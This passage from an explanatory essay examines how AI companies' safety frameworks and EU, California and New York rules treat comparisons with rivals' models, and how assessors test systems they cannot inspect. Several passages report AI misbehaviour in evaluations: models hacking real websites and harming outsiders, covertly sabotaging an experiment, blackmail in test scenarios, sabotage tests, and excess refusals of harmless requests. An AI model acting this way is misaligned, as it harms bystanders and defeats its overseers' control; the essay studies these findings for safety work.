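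Meta, Microsoft and Amazon considered other models earlier, when deciding whether a model was dangerous enough to need special treatment. Under Meta's framework, a model is "critical" only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. Taken literally, this means that if two companies each released a model capable of the same catastrophe, neither model would be critical, because an attacker could use the other one. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the definition.

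Microsoft considered how much a model adds to the tools and information already available, including open-weight models. Amazon considered whether a model gives material help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond "publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Those tools might include other companies' models, though Amazon did not mention them.

Outsiders will find a comparison with a rival's model harder to detect when a company makes it early, while deciding whether its own model has crossed a risk threshold. OpenAI promised to make an announcement if it lowered a safeguard. But if a company decides that its model never crossed the threshold because a rival's model is equally dangerous, it has no safeguard to lower, so it has nothing to announce.

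Anthropic's current policy contains a better reason to adjust security to competitors' conduct than the other clauses, under which a rival's bad behaviour merely makes a company's own contribution look small. The policy recommends that developers of the most powerful systems protect their models against the strongest plausible thieves, who might include other AI developers. If a credible safety regime bound all of those developers, they would no longer need to treat one another as threats, so a rival's good behaviour would remove some of the danger.

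### What a company has to get right before it relaxes a safeguard

The GovAI researchers accept that the argument for relaxing safeguards has some intuitive appeal, since a company may reasonably wonder why it should pay for mitigations that do not make the world noticeably safer. They note that people occasionally reason this way about dangerous pathogens. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, unlike AI developers.

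A company that wants to relax a safeguard has to judge whether the rival's model is dangerous enough to matter, whether the rival's mitigations are weaker, and whether weakening its own would leave the total risk about the same. If it has an 80% chance of being right on each question and its errors are independent, it would get all three right only about half the time.

Companies struggle to measure even their own models' capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections although it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them, and it said such evaluations are inherently difficult. A company judging a rival's model may have only the rival's published results, which can be incomplete, rest on different tests or overstate the model's performance. If the company overestimates the rival's model, it will weaken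 its own safeguards in response to a danger that doesn't exist.

It may also underestimate the rival's mitigations, some of which are secret. Two companies can achieve equivalent protection in different ways, such as by training a model to refuse dangerous requests or filtering them out. An outsider therefore cannot conclude that a rival's model is less safe just because it lacks a particular filter.

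Even a company that knew everything about its rival's model would have to predict how lowering its own mitigations would affect total risk. The frameworks do not define how large an increase counts as "meaningful". For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues identify conditions under which total risk would stay the same if a company lowered its mitigations to the level of an equally capable rival. Attackers would have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using the two models together.

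In the invented cyberattack example, a perfect filter would prevent only one attack a year, partly because four of the attackers would switch to a rival's model. If two of those four had never heard that the rival's model could help them, or could not get it to run, the filter would prevent three attacks. The company's marginal risk would triple, even though neither model had changed.

The GovAI researchers call the assumptions about awareness and switching questionable. They think switching is probably easy in most cases, but moving from a commercial service to an open-weight model can take computing power and skill. They also think attackers would probably gain something from combining models. One model might be better at finding a weakness in a computer system and another at writing the program to exploit it, so an attacker could need both.

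The argument is weaker still for AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, because the risks from all such systems are present at once, without an attacker having to choose between them. If one system has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, a second such system brings the combined chance to almost 2%, assuming the two are independent. Several escaped systems might also exchange code or strategies, making them harder to contain.

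### Does it help to be stricter than one's rivals?

Even accurate judgements could erode safety standards across the industry. Williams and colleagues warn of a "race to the bottom", in which one company drops a safeguard and others follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage, so the least responsible company sets the standard for everyone. To reduce this danger, OpenAI's clause requires the company to keep stronger safeguards than its rival, but safeguards slightly better than the worst company's can still be far weaker than the ones OpenAI started with. Safeguards can also erode gradually, in a "boiling frog" effect, unless a regulator tracks the cumulative change.

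A company can also harm itself by relaxing its safeguards. If it once recognised a risk and guarded against it, it will struggle to persuade a court that the resulting harm was unforeseeable. Strict safeguards have benefits as well as drawbacks, since a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff.

Anthropic has a similar fear but draws a different conclusion. Its older policy committed it to keeping the absolute risk of its models acceptable whatever other developers did. In its current policy, it argues that this commitment could backfire. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

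Both sides fear that the least careful company will end up in charge, but they disagree about what happens when a careful company holds back. Its restraint protects everybody if its rivals follow, but otherwise its customers and influence pass to companies that care less. Anthropic writes in its February 2026 Risk Report that several of its methods for testing and training models are now in wide use, which is some evidence that rivals do follow. But adopting a free testing tool requires little sacrifice, so it is a poor indication of whether the same rival would join a six-month pause.

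The collective-action argument therefore justifies refusing to pause much better than it justifies removing an ordinary safeguard. A company might lose its place among the leaders if it paused for a long time, but almost certainly not if it filtered questions about biological weapons. Anthropic's policy broadly reflects this difference. The company promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons regardless of what its competitors do. It has moved the most expensive security measures, which would protect its models from theft by hostile states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

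The argument also assumes that Anthropic is safer than whoever would overtake it. If that company had better safeguards, the world would lose much less, and might even gain. A developer that justifies its pace by pointing to careless rivals therefore has to check whether any of them is more careful than it is. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis does not encourage this check, because it covers only arguments that Anthropic's own risks are relatively lower.

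Williams and Freund viewed Anthropic's rewrite of its policy rather negatively at first, but came to view it more favourably. They disliked the loss of the earlier commitment to pause if the company could not make its models acceptably safe. They also point out that the old policy began with strong future safeguards, which Anthropic could weaken if its rivals did less, while the new one begins with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if its rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

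After closer study, Williams and Freund concluded that the Risk Reports and a new public list of safety goals add significant value and help compensate for the changes. They also compared the rewrite with the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, but by its own account it would then have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception for careless rivals, which would have tempted it to call its marginal risk small even when it wasn't. Or it could admit that it would probably not pause, and publish more about its risks. Williams and Freund prefer the honest admission. They had never thought a pause likely, and they note that Anthropic did not lower any existing mitigation.

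This judgement about the policy is reasonable, but it leaves GovAI's earlier criticism of comparisons with rivals in place. A company that publishes its reasoning can still be wrong about its competitors, and outsiders can spot the mistake only if the reasoning includes the evidence. Williams and Freund themselves complain that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They also worry that other companies will cite the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering the same transparency.

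They also argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for laws that bind everyone. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed legal obligations for companies that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. In its policy, Anthropic also favours outside bodies that would decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is adequate. Such a body could examine A's and B's evidence side by side, which A cannot do.

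### Competitors in Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has probably not yet had to publish a competitive landscape analysis, because the duty applies only when it considers the risk across the industry to be high. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated every risk it had prioritised as low or very low. In the August edition, it raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

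Competitors still appear in several roles in the February report. Anthropic wrote that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible". It said this was true of both its marginal risk and the hypothetical industry-wide risk that it called absolute. Readers cannot check the claim about marginal risk, because Anthropic gave no estimate of the risk from other developers' actual systems. The closest it came was a remark that publicly known tricks for getting around refusals work on most AI models that lack filters like Anthropic's. That comparison favours Anthropic, though it may well be accurate.

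Some competitors use Anthropic's models, and the report also considers whether a misaligned model could sabotage research inside another AI company. A competitor's safeguards directly affect this risk from Anthropic's own product, because good monitoring at the other company could catch the sabotage. Anthropic admitted that it knows less about how outside organisations use its models than about how its own staff use them.

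Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic says it may be speeding up its competitors. Releasing a capable model may attract investment to the whole industry, and rivals may infer how the model works or train their own systems on its answers (which Anthropic's terms forbid). Those rivals might then build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Anthropic called this a meaningful caveat to its conclusion that risks were low. It deserves credit for including the caveat, because an assessment limited to its own models would have missed this effect.

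The report's discussion of benefits describes how Anthropic develops safety practices, makes them cheaper and passes them on to other developers. It lists techniques the company has published for training and testing models, and for resisting theft and misuse. Anthropic also hopes to advise governments when other developers play down the risks. In every example of a safety practice moving between companies, the practice comes from Anthropic. Neither this discussion nor the executive summary names a practice at which a competitor does better.

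That omission matters because Anthropic was trying to describe its "differential" impact, meaning the good it does beyond what the industry as a whole does. If a competitor had a better way of detecting sabotage, for instance, Anthropic's contribution in that area would be smaller, and Anthropic could benefit from learning the competitor's method. Anthropic wrote that it might have to rely more on the discussion of benefits if the risks rose. That discussion would then need to include practices that Anthropic had learned from others or should learn from them.

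The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a mostly favourable but sceptical commentary, that the August report again covered both absolute and marginal risk. He also describes a test in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only during a large review of past tests, which it began because of events at OpenAI. Thezvi takes this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's assurance that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model.

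In this case, the useful information was about a competitor's failure. Anthropic could act on it without knowing whether OpenAI's models were safer or more dangerous than its own. Anthropic now discloses its own failures partly to prompt other developers to run similar checks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

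## What do AI laws and codes say about comparison with other developers' models?

Anthropic chose to search its past tests after hearing about events at OpenAI. In the European Union, a company may have to reopen its own safety assessment after a rival's accident, but not because a rival has a better safeguard. Neither the EU's code of practice for advanced AI nor the laws of California and New York require a developer to disclose that a competitor has a safer model.

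The EU code has detailed rules for comparing models, but they mainly let companies skip some checks. All three texts also refer to industry standards or good practice, which can require a developer to keep up with its competitors without requiring it to name the one that is ahead.

### The legal force of the EU code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", roughly meaning large-scale harm that only the most capable models could cause. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code is voluntary, and its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed. Companies that do not sign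 must still obey the Act but can show compliance in other ways.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the EU AI Act.

According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can demand information, gain access to models and order recalls from 2 August 2026. Models released before 2 August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027. A company that wrongly skips a check therefore risks enforcement, although it is unclear how strictly the Commission will read the Code's vaguer terms.

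### When a model counts as "similarly safe or safer"

The full chapter, available online as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has an appendix on models that are "similarly safe or safer". A company can claim this status for a new model by comparing it with a "safe reference model" on one systemic risk at a time, such as help with biological weapons.

The reference model must meet three conditions:

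1. It was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. Otherwise, it must have gone through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, must have received its safety report (called a Model Report).
2. The company making the comparison has "sufficient visibility" into the reference model, including its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safety mitigations.
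3. The company has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then compare well with it:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher on quick tests of general capability and of the capabilities relevant to the risk. The company can ignore negligible differences and minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
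3. The company knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or mitigations that could materially raise the risk, and has no other reason to think the new model is more dangerous.

High scores count against the new model because a more capable model can do more damage. In an invented example, the reference model correctly answers 40 out of 100 questions about handling dangerous viruses and the new model answers 38, so the new model passes on capability. But if the company has removed a filter that blocked such questions, the new model fails the last condition, since a weaker model may be more dangerous if it answers questions that a stronger one refuses.

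The visibility condition usually limits companies to comparisons with their own models. Under the Code, a company is presumed to have enough visibility into its own models and into any other model for which it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, but the download may not include information about how the model was trained. If the open model was released after July 2025, its developer must also have completed the assessment and submitted a Model Report, which a developer that hasn't signed the Code may never have done.

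A company will therefore mostly use the rule for a smaller or cheaper version of a model it has already assessed. This makes sense, because repeating an outside evaluation for a weaker version of the same model would often waste the evaluators' time. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. The experts who led the drafting expected only 5 to 15 companies to fall under the systemic-risk duties, but warned that the Act's threshold for computing power might soon cover hundreds of models.

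The exception for older models is harder to defend. A company could exempt a new model from outside evaluation by comparing it with an early 2025 model that no outsider had evaluated either. This loophole should shrink as models improve, since a company's latest flagship will usually outscore its old models.

The allowance for minor increases could also let risk build up over successive models, if a company used each new model as the reference for the next. The Code does not clearly rule this out, although the company must still find each model's risk acceptable. If a reference model later stops qualifying, the company has six months to find another or carry out the steps it skipped.

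### What the comparison lets a company skip

| What the company may skip | Where the comparison must hold |
|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outsiders before release | For the risk in question |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | For the risk in question |
| Six-monthly updates to the Model Report, otherwise due for its most capable models | For every systemic risk it has identified |
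| Publishing a summary of the Model Report | For the model, though the Code does not specify which risks |
| Publishing a summary of its safety framework | For all the company's models |

The company must still test the model itself, decide whether the risk is acceptable and send the AI Office a Model Report. If it relies on the rule, it must explain in the report how both models meet the conditions. The AI Office can check the comparison, but the public may never see it. A competitor that wanted to cite the model as a safer alternative would have less evidence, because it might find no public summary or outside evaluation.

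Companies may well start to use the rule routinely. METR (2025) published a sample safety framework for developers to adapt, which includes a section on similarly safe or safer models.

The rule is better in one respect than the company clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards when a rival is careless. A reference model must pose acceptable risk, so a company cannot justify its own model by pointing to a dangerous one. But the rule covers only a new model that is about as safe as the reference model, or safer. It has no provision for a company that finds its model is less safe than someone else's.

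### Companies A and B under the rule

Suppose A wants to avoid an outside evaluation by using the model behind B's assistant as its reference. A can run the quick tests through B's public interface, but that gives A little visibility into the model. If B's model came out after July 2025, A also needs to know whether the AI Office has received B's Model Report.

The Code assumes visibility when a company has access to the reference model's weights and the other necessary information, but it does not require companies to show visibility this way. A might therefore be able to show it without the weights. Companies that lack information about a reference model must allow a wide safety margin. But A does not know why B's assistant behaves better, so it would struggle to show that its own mitigations were as good.

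The rule would fail even if B opened all its files to A. A's staff believe that B's assistant is safer. If the files confirmed a material difference in a systemic risk, A's model would not qualify, and A would have to carry out the full assessment, including the outside evaluation. A would not have to report the failed comparison or mention B, because a company has to justify in its Model Report only the comparisons it relies on. At most, the AI Office could ask for A's records of its key decisions.

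The chapter may not cover the harm that matters most to the hospital. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation involves strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, so it doesn't include giving a patient wrong information about a drug. For the chapter to cover such errors, A would need to identify a wider risk to public health. B's better record of not taking unrequested actions is easier to include, as evidence about loss of control.

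The other comparisons in a Model Report do not involve rivals either. A must explain how its model differs from A's other models on the market, and how test scores compare across versions of the model and, where relevant, with human scores. It must also tell the AI Office about any material changes its model brings to the wider risk landscape, such as a new design that advances the industry's capabilities. A might therefore have to report that its model is more capable than B's, without having to report that B's is safer.

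A must update its Model Report if a serious incident involving a "similar model" gives it reasonable grounds to think that its own case for acceptable risk no longer holds. The similar model can be a competitor's, and A can judge the similarity from public information. A might therefore have to reconsider its own safeguards if B's assistant caused a disaster, but it would have no such duty if B prevented the same disaster with a better safeguard.

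This difference makes some sense, because the Code's test is whether A's risk is acceptable in itself. An accident at B may show that A underestimated that risk, while B's success usually does not. But B's success would matter to the hospital at least as much as an accident at B would.

### The duty to use the "state of the art"

The Code's quality standards give A a stronger reason to study its rivals. In the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, "best practice" means the methods that providers of these advanced models accept as best at the time, and the "state of the art" is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

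Signatories must meet at least the state of the art when they evaluate a model, work out how it could cause harm, estimate the likelihood and severity of that harm, and test whether their mitigations work. The mitigations themselves need only be "appropriate", meaning suitable and necessary for their purpose, and signatories may achieve this with best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The Code's introductory recitals add that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

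A must therefore measure its assistant's dangers about as well as anyone can, but it may sometimes be able to rely on ordinary safeguards. The difference matters because A's staff suspect that B has a better safeguard, not a better test.

The Code does not explicitly require A to survey its rivals' safeguards. It requires A to gather information from beyond its own model and lists market analysis as one way to do this, but its example concerns what other models can do rather than how their developers control them. But A cannot tell where the forefront lies by looking only at its own work, so the most natural reading is that A must follow published research and read its competitors' published safety documents.

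A secret method cannot be best practice, because other companies cannot accept a method they have never heard of, but it could be at the forefront of technology, since the definition does not require publication. If the standard included secret methods, though, A could breach the Code without being able to know it. A workable reading would include only methods that a competent company could find out about.

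One of the recitals supports this reading. It counts more efficient methods as advances in the state of the art if companies "can demonstrate" that they are at least as safe or secure, and it suggests considering them for wider adoption. A company could hardly demonstrate this without showing somebody the results. If B publishes convincing results but keeps its method secret, A knows that less risk is achievable and has a good reason to look for its own method, but nobody could reasonably expect A to use B's.

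The AI Office can make the comparison better than A can because it receives both companies' Model Reports, almost always unredacted, and each must describe the safety mitigations and their limitations. If B's safeguard worked much better, officials could ask A why its own was still appropriate, though they would have to respect B's confidentiality. A must also keep a record of why it chose a particular method and supply it if the AI Office asks. That record would be a good place for A's honest opinion of B's safeguard, but the hospital would not see it.

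A company can meet all these standards without naming a competitor. A would breach the Code by using an outdated test, even if it admitted that B had a better one.

Under the Code, A may have to update its Model Report if someone, such as B, materially improves the best evaluation methods and this undermines A's case for acceptable risk. For example, if B published a more sensitive test for sabotage, A's reassuring results from an older test might no longer be enough. The Code has no equivalent rule for when someone develops a better safeguard.

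### Open models and security

Commitment 6 of the Code requires companies to protect their models against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Google DeepMind's security clause uses similar reasoning about theft.

The conditions are much easier to meet than those for a safe reference model, because the open model does not have to be safe and the company does not need to know how its developer trained it. The Code does not specify how to measure inferiority, and its list of contents for a Model Report does not include a justification for this exemption. A model could be worse than an open model at most tasks but better at finding software flaws, an ability a thief might want. A cautious company would claim the exemption only if its model were inferior in every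 capability relevant to a serious risk.

Each powerful open release also exempts more models. If another developer published the weights of a model that outperformed A's, A would no longer have to apply the protections under Commitment 6.

This exemption is reasonable for theft but not for tampering. The Code's security measures also include checks for sabotage of a model's training data, and an open model elsewhere doesn't protect the hospital if an intruder secretly alters the assistant it uses. The exemption would make more sense if it removed only the measures against theft and kept those against tampering.

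### California and New York

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that describes their approach to ten topics:

- national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices"
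- thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- mitigations
- reviews before release or extensive internal use
- assessment by third parties
- updates to the framework
- security of unreleased weights
- serious safety incidents
- internal governance
- risks from the developer's own use of its models

None of these requires a comparison with other developers. With each new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, but the summaries don't have to include a comparison either.

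The reference to best practices comes closest to requiring such a comparison, but it is weaker than the EU's "state of the art" standard. A method becomes a consensus best practice only once much of the industry has accepted it, so a safeguard that puts B ahead of everyone else does not yet qualify. A has to describe how it incorporates consensus best practices, but can do so without mentioning B.

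SB 53 limits one way a developer could use rivals' models to excuse its own. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Developers may exclude the risk from information that is publicly available in much the same form, but only if the source is not a foundation model (the law's term for a general-purpose AI model). If A's and B's assistants gave the same instructions for making a weapon, A could not exclude the risk by pointing to B's answers, though it could by pointing to a publicly available textbook with much the same instructions. Developers still set their own capability thresholds, however, and might compare their models with rivals' models when they do.

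The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. A might break this rule if it called its protection against biological weapons the best in the industry while its staff believed B's was better. Not mentioning B would probably be lawful, unless the omission made something else in the document misleading. The rule would not help the hospital with ordinary bad advice, because that falls far short of a catastrophe.

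New York's RAISE Act is very similar. The New York State Senate's version lists the same ten topics, requires developers to describe them "in detail" and does not require a comparison with rivals. It has the same exclusion for public information and ban on misleading statements. Both states let developers redact trade secrets. The New York act also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or company may be responsible for a harm, so A could still blame B's model in a dispute.

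The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The firm notes that the act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking power. The department might use this power to clarify what a detailed framework must contain, but it is uncertain whether it could require comparisons with competitors.

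Both laws could make a voluntary promise about rivals enforceable, because large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish. In California, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. In New York, the limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If A promised in its framework to disclose any rival safeguard against catastrophic risk that it believed was better than its own, it could face a penalty for failing to do so. A could remove the promise, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. Neither state requires such a promise, so A's lawyers might well advise against making it.

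## What can an assessor find out about a system it cannot inspect?

Company A can read what B publishes, test B's assistant itself, or rely on somebody with better access. It can learn a fair amount about how the assistant behaves in these ways, but much less about why. From weakest to strongest, the main sources of evidence are:

| Source | What it shows | What it hides | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
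| The rival's system cards and papers | The rival's own tests, safeguards and known faults | Tests the rival did not run or publish | Makes the rival look too safe, unless it is unusually frank |
| Tests through a public interface | How the product behaves now | Causes and rare failures | Makes the rival look too safe |
| Tests by agreement between companies | How the model behaves with some filters off | Training, and the finished product | Either way, because each company's tests suit its own models |
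| Independent evaluators | How several companies' models do on one test | The product as sold, if the filters are off | Too dangerous if the filters are off, too safe if the model recognises the test |
| Open weights | Nearly everything about the model's behaviour | How the developer trained it | Makes the developer's own hosted service look too dangerous |

The order is only a rule of thumb. For example, a hospital might learn more from asking B's assistant 500 ordinary medical questions than from an expert study of how B's model behaves in a cyberattack.

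### The rival's own documents

System cards and research papers take little effort to use, and they are often the only source on matters that no outsider can test. But the developer chooses the tests, and it can only test for faults it has thought of. For example, Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as the break-ins it found in its past cybersecurity tests. Its system cards had described only milder misbehaviour. A competitor that relied on those cards would have thought Anthropic's models safer than they were.

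Anthropic's first account of the break-ins was also too favourable. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed three incidents and described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were working in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them carry on, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what they believed. It also found a fourth incident that its first search had missed, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

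This kind of candour can distort a comparison in the opposite direction. A company that searches millions of transcripts and publishes four incidents looks worse than one that never searched. If B has disclosed four incidents and a third company has disclosed none, A cannot conclude that the third company's model is safer.

### Ratings of written policies

Outside organisations also score companies' documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

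They also calculated that a company would score 51% if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion, so even Anthropic could have gained 17 percentage points by copying its peers. These better commitments are unusually accessible outside alternatives because the frameworks are public. Any company can write the same promises into its own framework, though keeping them may be expensive.

Companies had most to learn from one another about governance, such as who makes decisions and who audits them. The median score for governance was 20%, and combining the companies' best practices would have raised it to 75%. For risk analysis, the figures were 17% and 28%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, but that researchers may still have to develop methods for analysing AI risks.

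These scores measure written policy, not safety. A company may break its promises, or monitor its models carefully without having promised to. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they scored whether commitments existed, not how good they were, and that scoring involves judgement. They published their reasons for all 780 scores, so a reader can check whether a company lost marks on something important. A could use the scores to argue that B has made more commitments, but not that B's assistant misleads fewer patients.

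The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index rates AI companies more broadly, using 33 indicators. It has the same drawback for the hospital, which can learn very little from a company's overall grade about how one product answers a question about a drug.

### Tests through a public interface

A can put the same requests to both assistants and compare the answers. This tests B's whole product as the hospital would buy it, including any filters and hidden instructions. A has to choose the right interface, though, because the consumer product can behave differently from a model reached through the API, the separate channel that software developers usually use. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's models through the API and warned in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that many of their findings would not carry over to ChatGPT, which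 can have extra instructions and filters.

A still cannot tell from the answers alone whether B relies on better training or on a filter. The hospital does not need to know which, but A does if it wants to copy the safeguard.

A small test will also miss rare failures. Suppose B's assistant seriously misleads one patient in every 1,000 conversations. In a test of 300 conversations, A has about a 74% chance of seeing no such failure. The same test would miss rare failures in A's own assistant, but A also has complaints and records from real customers. A therefore knows about rare faults in its own product that it could not have discovered in B's, which makes B's look better than it is.

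A's choice of questions can also favour either side. If A's testers collected questions that A's assistant had handled badly, B's assistant will probably do better on them simply because it has different weaknesses. But if A has since trained its assistant to handle those questions, A's assistant will have the advantage. A fairer test would use questions that neither company had worked with, as far as B's terms of use allow a competitor to test its assistant.

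### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both ran their tests through the API. Each company relaxed some filters around its own models so that the other could complete its tests, but left the safeguards trained into the models in place.

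Bowman and colleagues, who ran Anthropic's half, found that o3 often behaved as well as Anthropic's own best public models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. But o3 refused harmless requests most often, in about 4% of the extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. In a scenario that tempted models to use blackmail, o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%, but Anthropic had modified the set-up for these two models, so these figures cannot be compared with those for other models.

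Anthropic had therefore told the public that a competitor's model was safer than its own in some respects, which A is hesitating to do. The comparison was careful about the details and did Anthropic no obvious harm. But a reader could still get the wrong impression of o4-mini, because the report's summary praises it together with o3, while a later passage lists it among the models that did worse on many measures.

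OpenAI (2025) reported mixed results for Claude. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly on a test of whether a model would keep a password secret. OpenAI also ran 13 simulated situations, 100 times each, that tempted a model to break the rules and lie about it. Sonnet 4 and o3 misbehaved least often, and there was almost no difference between the two companies' models overall.

The results on false statements are the most useful for A and B. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests, so they made few false statements. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but also more false ones. In a test of short factual questions, o3 and the two Claude models had roughly the same ratio of correct to incorrect answers.

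Suppose one assistant answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 20 right, while another answers 90 and gets 60 right. Both are right two-thirds of the time when they answer, but the first makes 10 false statements and the second makes 30. A hospital might prefer the first for drug doses but find it useless for almost everything else. If A writes that B's assistant "misleads users less often", it should also report how often each assistant declined to answer. OpenAI ran these tests without web search and noted that all the models did extremely well with it, so the difference might disappear in a product that can search the web.

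Both companies warned against exact comparisons, since each knew its own models better and had more access to them. Their tests also erred in both directions:

- Anthropic used a text-only set-up designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with their tools in about 6% of transcripts.
- In a test of hidden sabotage, the Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's. Anthropic attributed most of this gap to its own equipment, which did not preserve the models' reasoning between steps. Clumsy testing had made the rival look safer.
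- OpenAI had developed some of its hardest tests by searching for weaknesses in its own models, which also favoured the rival.
- OpenAI's automated grader sometimes mistook a tactful refusal for compliance. This happened more often with Claude, so it made the rival look more dangerous. After checking by hand, OpenAI concluded that most of Claude's apparent disadvantage against o3 and o4-mini on one test of disguised harmful requests came from such errors.

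A would have made the same mistakes with B's assistant and might never have noticed them without B's help. OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings.

By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic Opus 4.1. All the models tested are now several generations old, so the findings are mainly useful for what they show about method. It is unclear whether the two companies have repeated the exchange. Bowman and colleagues expected such joint work to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because it takes a lot of organising, and thought that releasing the tests publicly would scale better.

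Researchers at Anthropic have continued to test competitors' models. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran simulations with models from Anthropic and five other developers. In one scenario, a model working in an AI laboratory objected to an experiment it had to run. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one of 20. The other ten models took no covert action in 200 runs combined.

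Lynch and colleagues say that 20 runs are too few to rank the models. A model with no sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true sabotage rate of about 16%, by the statistical method they use for their error bars. They had also refined the scenario against particular models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another model might have failed in a version they never tried.

### Independent evaluators

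An independent evaluator has no product to sell and can give every company's model the same test. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, also gets access that a competitor would not. Companies let it switch off filters that the public cannot switch off. *Investigating models for misalignment* describes the institute's tests of a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

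UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times in July 2026 with seven models that worked by themselves over many steps. In 10 of those runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

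These figures cannot support a precise comparison. The runs were not independent, because some models reused accounts that an earlier model had left behind. In some runs, faulty instructions led the model to believe that the task had no permitted solution. The other five models stayed within bounds, but they had only 44 runs between them. A model that misbehaves in one run out of ten would complete nine runs without misbehaving almost 40% of the time.

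The institute then designed a larger test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 100 simulated scenarios. Each model had a cybersecurity task with a defined target, and the researchers recorded whether it tried to deliver malicious code to someone unconnected to the task.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it tried |
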